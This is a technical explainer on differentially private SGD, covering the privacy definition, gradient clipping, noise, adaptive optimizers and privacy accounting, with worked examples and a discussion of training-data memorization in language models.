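# Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD): how it works, and why it was hard to scale from MNIST to large transformers

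## What differential privacy promises about a trained model

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a neural network so that no single record in the training data can change the result by more than a stated amount. At each training step, it limits how much any one example can change the network's parameters and adds random noise to the combined change. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave the method the form that most later work uses and tested it on small image classifiers. Getting it to work on large transformers, the networks behind current language models, took years longer, and much of the difficulty comes from the strictness of the privacy guarantee.

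### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An input, say the pixels of an image, passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer. The loss is a number that measures how wrong those scores are on a training example. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving all the parameters a small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

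Computing that gradient over a whole dataset for every small move is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random group of B examples, a batch, and uses their average gradient instead:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ, xᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, ℓ(θ, xᵢ) for the loss on example xᵢ, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. An epoch is one pass through the data. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so with batches of 600 an epoch takes 100 steps. Abadi and colleagues trained their non-private baseline network for about 100 epochs, so each image could affect the weights about 100 times.

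A transformer is a neural network for sequences. Software cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. In every layer, an attention step updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors. The network computes the mixing weights from the vectors, so a pronoun's vector can take in information from a name forty words earlier. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. A transformer language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token.

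### Why training data leaks

The loss on a training passage falls as the model assigns more probability to that exact passage, and the formula does not distinguish English grammar from somebody's home address. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorization as the encoding of a specific training sequence in the weights, so that the model gives it very high probability. This is why the model can sometimes output the sequence.

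Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often language models copy their training data when nobody is trying to make them do so. They took open models with public training data, gave them no prompt beyond the marker that opens a document, sampled about 10,000 outputs from each, and searched the full training corpus for matches. For OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters, 41.4% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from the training data. Most of the long matches were duplicated boilerplate, such as coding exercises, so the figure is less serious than it sounds. More worryingly, 6.6% of outputs from Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, contained a stretch of 50 or more tokens that occurs exactly once in its training corpus.

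A model can reproduce predictable text without having memorized it, so some matches are not evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore insist on a comparison with similar text that the model never trained on. According to Barmina and colleagues' account of that work, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reproduced 10-token endings of unseen text about a quarter as often as those of training text. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.02% for unseen text and 0.74% for training text. A 50-token match is decent evidence of memorization, though Barmina and colleagues did not run the matched comparison on their own models.

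Even simple statistics and small models can leak individual data. The median of an odd-sized list of salaries is somebody's salary. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) gives the median as an example, along with the support vector machine, a classical classifier whose solution often consists of exact data points.

### The definition

Call two datasets d and d′ adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they are otherwise identical. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible outputs,

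Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

For DP-SGD, M is the whole training procedure, including its random draws, and its output is the final weights. S can be any set of outcomes, such as all the weights that make a model complete Alice's address correctly. The inequality must also hold with d and d′ swapped, so adding Alice's record can't raise or lower the probability of any outcome by much. The guarantee is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can determine ε from the weights alone.

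The term δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee with ε alone fails. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be below 1/N, where N is the number of records, because δ = 1/N would allow an algorithm that picks one record at random and publishes it in full. Each record has a 1/N chance of being published, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, even though it always exposes someone's record. For MNIST, 1/N is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and Abadi and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁵.

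The factor e^ε shows how much a given ε allows. The table lists this factor, ignoring δ, for ε values of 0.5, 2 and 8, at which Abadi and colleagues reported their main MNIST results.

| ε | e^ε | An outcome with a chance of 1 in 10,000 without the record can rise to | A 50% suspicion that the record is in the data can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 62% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4 in 10,000 | 88% |
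| 8 | 2,981 | 2,981 in 10,000 | 99.97% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. An attacker who starts with even odds can reach odds of at most e^ε to 1. An ε of 0.5 leaves the attacker close to guessing, while at an ε of 8 the inequality alone would permit near-certainty. Abadi and colleagues call a single-digit budget "modest", but that description is too favorable for the upper end of the range. These figures are upper bounds, and a real attack may fall far short of them.

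An ε also means little without knowing the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. Abadi and colleagues used one image with its label. For a language model, the unit might be a token sequence, a document, or everything a person wrote, and a per-document guarantee is much weaker for someone who wrote two hundred of the documents. The definition of adjacency also varies, and Bassily and colleagues call two datasets neighbors when one record is replaced by another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a procedure with a given ε under the add-or-remove rule may have up to twice that ε under the replacement rule.

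Differential privacy limits only what one person's record adds to a trained model, so the model can still learn about people in general. For example, if a network trained on medical records learns the link between smoking and lung cancer, someone could use it to infer that a smoker is at higher risk, whether or not that smoker's record was in the data.

### A noisy count

The usual way to satisfy the definition is to compute the true answer and add noise. How much noise depends on the sensitivity of the computation, meaning the largest change in the answer that one record can cause. For an answer that is a vector, such as a gradient, the change is the length of the difference. If the function f has sensitivity S, the Gaussian mechanism releases

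f(d) + a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation S · σ

For ε below 1, the textbook choice σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε is enough.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, and the true count is 412. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so S = 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives σ = 4.84 / 0.5, or about 9.7, so the published count will be within 19 of the true one about 95% of the time. Error of that size is tolerable for a count of 412 and negligible for a count of 100,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless. The noise is the same in all three cases because it depends on how much one patient can change the count, not on how many patients there are.

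In the count example, δ allows for rare outputs whose likelihood changes by more than a factor of e^0.5 when one patient is removed. Removing one diabetic patient lowers the true count from 412 to 411. A published value x is exp((x − 411.5)/σ²) times as likely under 412 as under 411. Since σ² is about 94, this factor exceeds e^0.5 only when x is above 458, almost five standard deviations above the mean. The chance of that is below one in a million, well below δ. Gaussian noise always has such a tail, so it can never meet the definition with δ = 0.

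### What follows from the definition

The textbook chapter *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists composition, group privacy and immunity to post-processing as inherent properties of the definition. DP-SGD requires composition and immunity to post-processing, and group privacy describes one of its limits.

Composition means that privacy losses add up. If one release is (ε₁, δ₁)-private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-private, the pair is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private, even if the answer to one query shaped the next. Some added loss is unavoidable, because if the hospital published its count 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the results and shrink the noise from 9.7 to about 1. Simple addition gives ε = 50 for those 100 releases. A training run consists of thousands of noisy releases, one per step, so simple addition gives a total too large to be a useful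 guarantee. Much of the later progress came from tighter bounds on the total privacy loss.

Computing something from a private output without going back to the data, called post-processing, cannot weaken the guarantee. For example, the hospital can round 405.3 to 405. Likewise, once a network's weights are private, so is every prediction or sentence it produces.

Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records at once, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. A procedure that is (0.5, 10⁻⁵)-private for one record has ε = 5 for a group of ten, and δ grows to about 0.002. If ε starts at 2 instead, it reaches 20 for ten records and the bound on δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee is meaningless. This matters for text because passages are often duplicated, and a guarantee for one document offers little protection to a passage that appears in fifty. Barmina and colleagues found that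 the first 50 tokens of a long match typically occurred dozens of times in the OLMo 3 corpus.

The guarantee also holds whatever else an attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues assume an adversary who has the model's parameters, knows exactly how the training worked, and may control some or all of the other training data. They were thinking of models that run on phones, where a hostile owner can inspect the weights.

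### Why noise on the finished weights fails

For some models simpler than neural networks, one can train as usual and add noise once to the final weights, as with the hospital's count. If the loss is strongly convex, it is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and a minimum amount of curvature everywhere. Removing one record out of n tilts the bowl slightly and shifts the lowest point by a distance that shrinks as n grows. Bassily and colleagues credit earlier researchers with showing that one can therefore release the lowest point with a calibrated amount of noise, but they also show that a more accurate method exists.

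A deep network's loss has many local minima, and which one a training run approaches can depend on the starting point, the order of the examples, and conceivably a single example that changed an early step. Nobody has a useful bound on how much the final weights could change if one record were removed. Abadi and colleagues wrote that noise sized for the worst case would "destroy the utility of the learned model".

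The gradients are easier to handle. A batch's gradient is a sum with one term per example, like a count, so if no term can exceed a fixed length, the sum's sensitivity is at most that length. One can add noise to the sum at each step and use composition to bound the total privacy loss across steps. By post-processing, the same guarantee covers the trained model, since it is computed from the noisy sums.

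### Before 2016

Gradient descent with noisy updates predates the work of Abadi and colleagues. Bassily and colleagues trace it to Williams and McSherry, who worked on logistic regression. *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates* (Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, 2013) made each SGD update private, using small batches that did not overlap. Each record therefore influenced only one update, which kept the privacy accounting simple but limited training to a single pass over the data.

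Bassily and colleagues dropped the restriction. Their algorithm picks one record at random at each step, adds Gaussian noise to its gradient, and repeats this about n² times. The random choice limits the total privacy loss over so many steps, because any given record is left out of nearly all of them and an observer cannot tell which ones used it. They proved that the accuracy is close to the best that any private algorithm can guarantee for convex losses. For a dataset the size of MNIST, though, n² steps means 3.6 billion, or 60,000 epochs. The privacy proof also assumes a known upper bound on the length of every example's gradient, and deep networks have no such bound.

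In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) trained deep networks in a system where several participants keep their data to themselves and upload only a selection of their gradients to a shared server, after truncating each value and adding noise. They stated the privacy budget per parameter, but the total for an epoch is that budget times the number of gradients uploaded. Their convolutional network for MNIST had 105,506 parameters, so a participant who uploads 10% of the gradients at a seemingly strict budget of 0.1 each uses an ε of about 1,055 in a single epoch. Abadi and colleagues put the total privacy loss per participant on MNIST at more than several thousand. At ε = 3,000, the factor e^ε has over 1,300 digits, which makes the bound too loose to rule anything out. Abadi and colleagues aimed for a single-digit ε for the whole model over the whole training run.

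## One training step: sampling, clipping and adding noise

Each step of DP-SGD computes one noisy sum of gradients and moves the weights by it. Abadi and colleagues start from random weights and repeat the step T times, a number they fix in advance. Whoever runs the training also sets the learning rate η, the clipping norm C (the maximum length of one example's gradient), the noise multiplier σ and the batch size B. With N examples in the dataset, a step goes as follows:

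1. Include each example in the batch independently, with probability q = B/N. This is Poisson sampling.
2. For each example in the batch, compute its own gradient: gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θ, xᵢ)
3. Clip it: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C)
4. Sum, add noise and divide: g̃ = (1/B) · (Σ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I))
5. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η · g̃

Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The noise term N(0, σ²C²I) is a vector with one independent Gaussian draw per parameter, each with standard deviation σC.

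### What each line contributes to the guarantee

Clipping scales any gradient longer than C down to length C, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter gradients unchanged. The sum's sensitivity is therefore at most C, and adding noise with standard deviation σC makes line 4 an instance of the Gaussian mechanism.

Sampling lowers the privacy loss further, for the same reason as in Bassily and colleagues' algorithm. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual rule that a step which is (ε, δ)-private for the batch is about (qε, qδ)-private for the whole dataset. With batches of 600 from MNIST, q is 0.01, so both parameters shrink about a hundredfold. This reduction depends on keeping each batch secret, including its exact size. The size varies around 600 with a standard deviation of about 24, which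 is inconvenient because hardware works best with fixed shapes. Abadi and colleagues' proof assumes independent draws, but they shuffled the data and cut it into equal groups, so their guarantee strictly covers a slightly different procedure from the one they ran.

The divisor in line 4 is the expected batch size, a constant. If it were the actual count, removing one example would also rescale the contributions of all the others. Dividing by a constant and updating the weights use the data only through the noisy sum, so both are post-processing. The privacy analysis covers the weights after every step, not only the last, so De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, could average the weights from many steps without increasing ε.

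DP-SGD assumes that each example's gradient depends only on that example. Batch normalization, long a standard layer in image networks, violates this assumption because it rescales each image's internal values using the mean and variance of the whole batch. Removing one image would change the gradients of all the other images in the batch, so De and colleagues replaced the layer with one that normalizes within a single image.

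Ordinary training often clips gradients too, to avoid an occasional huge step, and clipping the average is usually enough for that. It is not enough for privacy, because one example can still change the clipped average greatly. Suppose that 2,999 examples have a gradient of +1 in some direction and one has −10,000. The average is about −2.3, and clipping it at 1 gives −1. Without the outlier, the average is +1, so one example has changed the step by 2 and reversed its direction. A larger batch doesn't prevent this, because the outlier's gradient could be larger still. Clipping each gradient at 1 before averaging limits the change from one example to 1/3,000, so the noise needed to protect a clipped average would be 6,000 times as large.

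### A batch of three

For example, a model with two parameters might have gradients of (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.5) on a batch of three examples. Their lengths are 5, 0.6 and 0.5, so with C = 1, clipping changes only the first, dividing it by 5 to give (0.6, 0.8). This introduces a systematic error, called clipping bias, into the mean gradient, which changes from (1.2, 1.17) to (0.4, 0.1). The step is now about a quarter as long, and its direction has shifted from about 44° above the horizontal axis to about 14°.

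With σ = 1, the noise on each coordinate of the mean has a standard deviation of σC/B = 0.33, more than three times the second coordinate, 0.1. In a batch of 3,000 with the same mix of gradients, the standard deviation falls to 0.00033, but the clipped mean is still (0.4, 0.1), so the bias from clipping is unchanged.

The next table shows how the same three gradients fare under other values of C, again with σ = 1 and B = 3.

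| C | Direction of the clipped mean | Length of the clipped mean | Noise per coordinate | Length divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44° | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 14° | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | −7° | 0.054 | 0.033 | 1.6 |

At C = 5, clipping introduces no bias, but the noise is as large as the signal. Lowering C improves the signal-to-noise ratio but increases the bias in the gradient's direction. Below C = 0.5, clipping shortens all three gradients, so lowering C further shrinks signal and noise by the same factor and changes neither their ratio nor the direction.

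### When clipping bias matters

*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives a small example in which the bias makes training converge to the wrong value. A model with a single parameter x is fitted to three data points, −3, −3 and 9, with a loss of ½(x − a)² for each point a. The best x is their mean, 1, where the gradients are 4, 4 and −8. Clipping at 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, whose mean is 1/3 instead of 0, so the next step moves x away from the optimum, toward −3. Training converges to x = −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. In the paper's other example, the points are −3 and 3. The clipped gradients cancel everywhere between −2 and 2, so training can stall at any point in that interval.

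Chen and colleagues also suggested why DP-SGD works in practice despite this. If the per-example gradients scatter symmetrically around their mean, clipping removes roughly as much on one side as on the other. They proved that the expected step then still points downhill. When they projected gradients from training on two real datasets onto random planes, the distributions were lopsided at the start of training but soon looked symmetric.

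This is only partly reassuring. Random two-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data often look symmetric even when the data are not. The proven rate of progress also depends on the probability that an example's gradient lies within C/4 of the mean, which can be tiny when C is small. Symmetry may fail badly when training is spread over several organizations or devices whose data differ. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that clipping can prevent convergence in that setting even without noise.

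Chen and colleagues propose adding noise to each gradient before clipping, which makes the distribution of gradients more symmetric. This reduces the bias for any distribution, but it makes the steps more erratic.

### From the median to clipping almost everything

Abadi and colleagues advised setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training, so that clipping shortens about half of them. In the batch of three, the median is 0.6. Computing a median from private data uses up some privacy, and so does trying several values of C and keeping the best. McMahan and colleagues say that the total privacy loss should include such losses.

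Later work used much smaller values of C. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) reported their best results in fine-tuning pretrained language models with a C so small that it clipped almost every gradient throughout training. In *Automatic Clipping*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported that this C was 0.1. They found that it clipped 100% of the gradients when GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained to write restaurant descriptions, but only 20 to 60% on average in successful runs on three sentence-classification tasks.

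The table above suggests why a small C can work better. Once C exceeds the length of every gradient, raising it further adds noise but no signal. Lowering it makes the direction less accurate but improves the signal-to-noise ratio. De and colleagues inferred from similar results that reducing the noise may matter more than reducing the bias from clipping.

A small C also makes every step shorter, so the learning rate has to rise to compensate. In the original formula, the best value of each setting depends on the other, and the results can be very sensitive to C. Bu and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The accuracy of an 18-layer network fell from 45% to 31% when C doubled, and to 0.1% when it quadrupled. A similar drop occurs with σ = 0, so extra noise can't be the whole explanation, and the longer steps are a likely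 cause.

De and colleagues separated the two settings by dividing the clipped gradients by C:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · (Σ ḡᵢ/C + N(0, σ²I))

The noise on each coordinate of the average is now σ/B, the noise-batch ratio, whatever C is, and the privacy guarantee is unchanged. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this form with C = 1 for transformers of up to 778 million parameters and checked that this threshold clipped most gradients.

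### Normalizing every gradient

If nearly every gradient ends up at length C anyway, one may as well give them all nearly the same length. Bu and colleagues' automatic clipping replaces line 3 with

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / (‖gᵢ‖ + 0.01)

The result always has length less than 1, so the guarantee is the same as for ordinary clipping with C = 1, and there is no clipping norm to tune. The constant 0.01 matters late in training, when gradients become small. A gradient of length 0.001 grows only to 0.09, whereas without the constant it would grow to 1, and the examples could keep cancelling one another as in the stalled case of −3 and 3. Bu and colleagues proved, under the same symmetry assumption that Chen and colleagues use, that with the constant the true gradient shrinks to zero at the same asymptotic rate as in ordinary SGD. Their bound doesn't reach zero if the constant is left out.

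Normalization shortens long gradients but also lengthens short ones. In the batch of three, (0, −0.5) nearly doubles in length, and the mean turns to about −7°, as it did with a very small C. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) criticizes this extra weight on small gradients, which often belong to examples the model already handles well, and proposes a different weighting.

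So far the choice between these rules has made little difference to accuracy. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary clipping, automatic clipping and the adaptive weighting on nine image and text datasets. The three were within half a percentage point of each other on every dataset, and automatic clipping trailed ordinary clipping on three. The practical benefit of automatic clipping is easier tuning, because only the learning rate has to be searched. This cut the work of tuning about fivefold in Bu and colleagues' experiments. The method that Xu and colleagues propose clips less in directions where gradients tend to be large and adds more of the noise there. It beat ordinary clipping by 1.3 percentage points on one image dataset and by half a point or less on the other eight.

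### Clipping by layer, and batches too large for memory

The algorithm as written treats the gradient for the whole network as one vector, but Abadi and colleagues clipped each layer's part separately, to a length of at most 4 in their MNIST runs. The total length is the square root of the sum of the squared layer lengths, so two layers clipped at 4 give a total of at most √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. To keep the total within C, m layers with equal bounds each need a bound of C/√m.

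Separate bounds suit networks whose layers have gradients of very different sizes, but they can shorten a gradient more than necessary. With four layers and C = 1, each layer gets a bound of 0.5. A gradient of length 1 that lies entirely in one layer loses half its length, though clipping the whole vector would leave it unchanged. As a compromise, McMahan and colleagues propose dividing each layer's part by its typical size, clipping the result as a single vector, adding the noise, and multiplying the sizes back in.

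Large batches can also contain thousands of examples, which seldom fit in memory together. Line 4 uses only the sum of the clipped gradients, so one can process the batch in small groups, clip each example's gradient, add it to a running total, and draw the noise once when the total is complete. This method, called gradient accumulation, gives the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Abadi and colleagues used the word "lot" for the full group and kept "batch" for the part the machine processes at one time.

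TensorFlow Privacy, Google's software library for private training, also offers a shortcut that differs from gradient accumulation. It averages the gradients of several examples, called a microbatch, and clips only the average. With microbatches of ten, 100 examples contribute ten vectors of length at most C to the sum instead of 100, while the noise stays the same. One example can also reverse the direction of its microbatch's clipped average, which changes the sum by up to 2C, so the privacy guarantee for a single example is weaker than the guarantee for a whole microbatch. McMahan and colleagues observe that using more, smaller microbatches often improves accuracy but slows training.

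Averaging gradients before clipping doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if they all come from the same record. De and colleagues used this for data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of an image. They averaged the gradients of several crops and reflections of each image and then clipped the average, so the clipping threshold still limited each image's total contribution to the update.

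### Feeding the noisy gradient to Adam

The privacy argument doesn't depend on how line 5 uses the noisy gradient, so any optimizer that works from gradients can take its place. Transformers usually train with Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square. The update is

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + γ)

where γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. A parameter with a steady gradient moves by about η per step, whether that gradient is large or small. DP-Adam applies this rule to g̃ at the same privacy cost as DP-SGD.

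Noise averages out of m, since it is as often positive as negative, but its square is always positive and accumulates in v. Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023) calculated in *DP-AdamBC* that the noise adds (σC/B)² to every entry of v. In one of their text-classification runs, with B = 256, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, this constant was 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ and dominated v. If one parameter has a steady gradient equal to a third of the noise's standard deviation, and another has a steady gradient three times that standard deviation, Adam would move both by about η. DP-Adam moves the first by about 0.32η and the second by 0.95η. When the noise dominates every entry of v, v̂ is nearly the same for all parameters, so dividing by its square root only rescales the step. DP-Adam then behaves like DP-SGD with momentum, which steps along a running average of past gradients. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the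 training curves of the two methods almost coincided.

Since σ, C and B are public, one can subtract the constant from v̂ without weakening the privacy guarantee. Tang and colleagues gained up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy this way. But later, in *DP-AdamW*, Chooi, Cong and colleagues (2025) found that the correction consistently lowered accuracy when applied to AdamW, a common variant of Adam. In *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers*, Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025) trained a transformer with a few million parameters to predict tokens, and most of the proposed repairs did worse than plain DP-Adam.

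Ganesh and colleagues argue that the corrected value is right on average but too noisy to use. When Adam averages v with its common decay rate of 0.999, the random error in v̂ is about 3% of the constant subtracted. If a parameter's squared gradient is smaller than that error, the result is mostly chance and often negative. Many parameters in a large model may be in this position.

Only one variant beat plain DP-Adam on their task. It divides each entry of a gradient by √v̂ from earlier steps, clips the result, adds noise and multiplies by √v̂ again, so parameters with small gradients receive less noise. McMahan and colleagues proposed a similar rescaling for layers. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites an earlier MNIST result in which this approach reached 95.4% accuracy at ε = 1.25, against 93.3% for DP-Adam. McKenna and colleagues still used plain DP-Adam in all their runs.

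### Rare examples

Examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have the longest gradients, so clipping shortens those gradients the most. In the batch of three, the gradient (3, 4) accounts for 82% of the total gradient length before clipping and 48% after. In Chen and colleagues' first example, clipping gives the point at 9 no more influence than it would have at a much shorter distance, so the two points at −3 determine the result.

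The noise imposes a further limit, which one can estimate. Suppose that k records share a pattern found nowhere else in the data, and that their gradients always push the weights in the same direction. About qk of these records appear in each batch, so over T steps they contribute at most TqkC to the sums. The noise in that direction grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to σC√T. The ratio of pattern to noise is therefore at most

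k · q · √T / σ

Abadi and colleagues illustrated their privacy accounting with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and T = 10,000, which give a ratio of k/4. With these values, a pattern in a single record reaches at most a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, too little to detect reliably. A pattern shared by 100 records could reach 25 standard deviations if their gradients agreed perfectly, which real gradients don't. DP-SGD can therefore learn about small groups in principle, but by design its noise hides facts that only one or two records contain.

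## Adding up the privacy cost of a training run

A privacy accountant combines the privacy losses from all the steps of a training run into a single ε for a chosen δ. The result depends heavily on which accountant is used. In Abadi and colleagues' 2016 example of 10,000 steps (100 epochs) with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, the methods below give values of ε from more than 300 down to about 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The algorithm and its noise are the same in every case, so the lower values come only from tighter proofs.

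### Why adding the ε values overstates the loss

The hospital's noisy count shows what goes wrong. Each published value is more or less likely with a diabetic patient's record in the data than without it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the privacy loss of the output:

c(o) = ln( Pr[M(d) = o] / Pr[M(d′) = o] )

A positive loss is evidence that the record is in the data, and a negative loss is evidence that it isn't. The loss is random because the output is random. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that for Gaussian noise and a sensitivity of 1, the loss is normally distributed with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. For the hospital's σ of 9.7, the mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.10. The hospital's ε of 0.5 is nearly five standard deviations above the mean, so a typical release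 leaks much less than its ε suggests.

If the hospital publishes the count 100 times with fresh noise each time, the privacy losses add. The mean grows a hundredfold, to 0.53, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold, to 1.03, because the random parts partly cancel. Adding the ε values gives a total of 50, which is about 48 standard deviations above the mean loss. The exact ε for the 100 releases at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 4.5.

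With δ = 0, simple addition can give the best possible bound. Steinke gives an example with Laplace noise in which k releases together can reach k times the loss of one. But this happens only if all k noise draws are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ. With a small positive δ, the bound can exclude such unlikely events.

### Strong composition

The first general improvement was the strong (or advanced) composition theorem, which *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) sets beside simple addition. If each of k steps is (ε, δ)-private, then for any δ′ > 0 the whole sequence is (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private, with

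ε′ = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

The first term covers the random variation in the total loss, which grows with √k. The second covers the average loss, which grows with k but is only about kε² when ε is small. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem gives a total ε of 5.8, while simple addition gives 100. The hospital's ε of 0.5 per release is too large for the theorem to help. For 100 releases, the theorem gives 56, while simple addition gives 50.

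### Sampling makes each step's ε small

DP-SGD gets its small per-step ε from random batches. Suppose that a step is ε-private for the batch, with δ = 0, and that d contains Alice's record while d′ does not. Let p be the probability of some outcome under d′. With probability 1 − q, the batch drawn from d leaves Alice out, and the outcome still has probability p. With probability q, the batch includes her, and the outcome has probability at most e^ε · p. Averaging the two cases multiplies p by at most 1 + q(e^ε − 1), so the ε of the step for the whole dataset is

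ε_step = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

*Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the general version, in which δ also shrinks to qδ. When ε is small, ε_step is close to qε, which is the usual rule McMahan and colleagues give.

In the 2016 example, the rule and the exact formula give very different results. Suppose half of the total δ goes to the steps and half to δ′. Each step then has a δ of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the batch before sampling, and the textbook formula for Gaussian noise gives the batch an ε of 5.84/4 = 1.46. (This is slightly outside the formula's stated range, but here the formula overestimates ε.) The rule reduces this to 0.0146 per step, and strong composition over 10,000 steps gives a total of 9.35. Abadi and colleagues report 9.34 for strong composition, so they presumably used the rule. The exact formula gives 0.0325 per step, for a total of about 27 by strong composition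 or 325 by simple addition. The published comparison therefore understates the new accountant's improvement over the old methods.

### The moments accountant

Strong composition uses only the ε and δ of each step, so it has to allow for the worst noise distribution with those values. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant instead uses what is known about Gaussian noise and random sampling. For each step, it computes the log moments of the privacy loss:

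α(λ) = ln E[ exp(λ · c(o)) ]

The expectation is over the random output o, and α(λ) is the maximum over all pairs of adjacent datasets and all possible outputs of earlier steps. A larger λ puts more weight on rare, large privacy losses.

Log moments are useful because they add across steps. The total loss is the sum of the steps' losses, so exp(λ × total loss) is a product with one factor per step. Each step draws fresh noise, so the expected value of its factor is at most that step's exp(α(λ)), whatever happened in earlier steps. The expected product is therefore at most the product of these bounds. Taking logarithms shows that the log moment of the run is at most the sum of the steps' log moments, or T times the log moment of one step if all T steps are identical.

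To get back to ε and δ, Abadi and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which says that a positive random quantity is at least t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Applied to exp(λc), it gives

Pr[c ≥ ε] = Pr[exp(λc) ≥ exp(λε)] ≤ exp(α(λ) − λε)

Now call an output bad if its loss is at least ε. By the definition of the loss, any other output is less than e^ε times as likely under d as under d′. The bad outputs together have a probability of at most exp(α(λ) − λε), which can serve as δ. This holds for every λ > 0, so one can choose the best:

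δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε)

Solving for ε gives ε = min over λ of (α(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

### The 2016 example by hand

The remaining quantity to compute is the log moment of one step. Adding Alice's record to a batch adds one vector of length at most C to the sum. If the axes are rotated so that this vector lies along the first one, the other coordinates have the same distribution with and without her. The log moment therefore depends on only two distributions of a single number, measured in units of C. Without Alice, the number is drawn from N(0, σ²), and with her, it is drawn from N(0, σ²) with probability 1 − q and from N(1, σ²) with probability q. The number of parameters does not appear in either distribution, so a network with a billion weights has the same ε as one with a thousand if σ, q and T are the same.

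Let r be the ratio of the density of N(1, σ²) to that of N(0, σ²). The ratio between the two distributions is then 1 + q(r − 1), and the log moment is the logarithm of the average of this ratio raised to the power λ + 1, over draws from N(0, σ²). In the binomial expansion of that power, the first-order term vanishes because r averages 1. The second-order term contains the average of (r − 1)², which is exp(1/σ²) − 1, or about 1/σ². This leaves

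α(λ) ≈ q² λ(λ + 1) / (2σ²)

The bound in Abadi and colleagues' lemma is twice this amount, which is still valid. The factor of ½ comes from the binomial coefficient in their proof.

With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and T = 10,000, the log moment of the run is about λ(λ + 1)/32. Since ln(1/δ) = 11.51,

ε ≈ (λ + 1)/32 + 11.51/λ

Raising λ increases the first term and decreases the second. For example, ε is 2.49 at λ = 5 and 1.39 at λ = 32. It is lowest near λ = 19, where ε = 0.625 + 0.606, or about 1.23. Abadi and colleagues obtained 1.26 by numerical integration. Most of the difference comes from approximating exp(1/σ²) − 1, which is 0.0645, as 0.0625.

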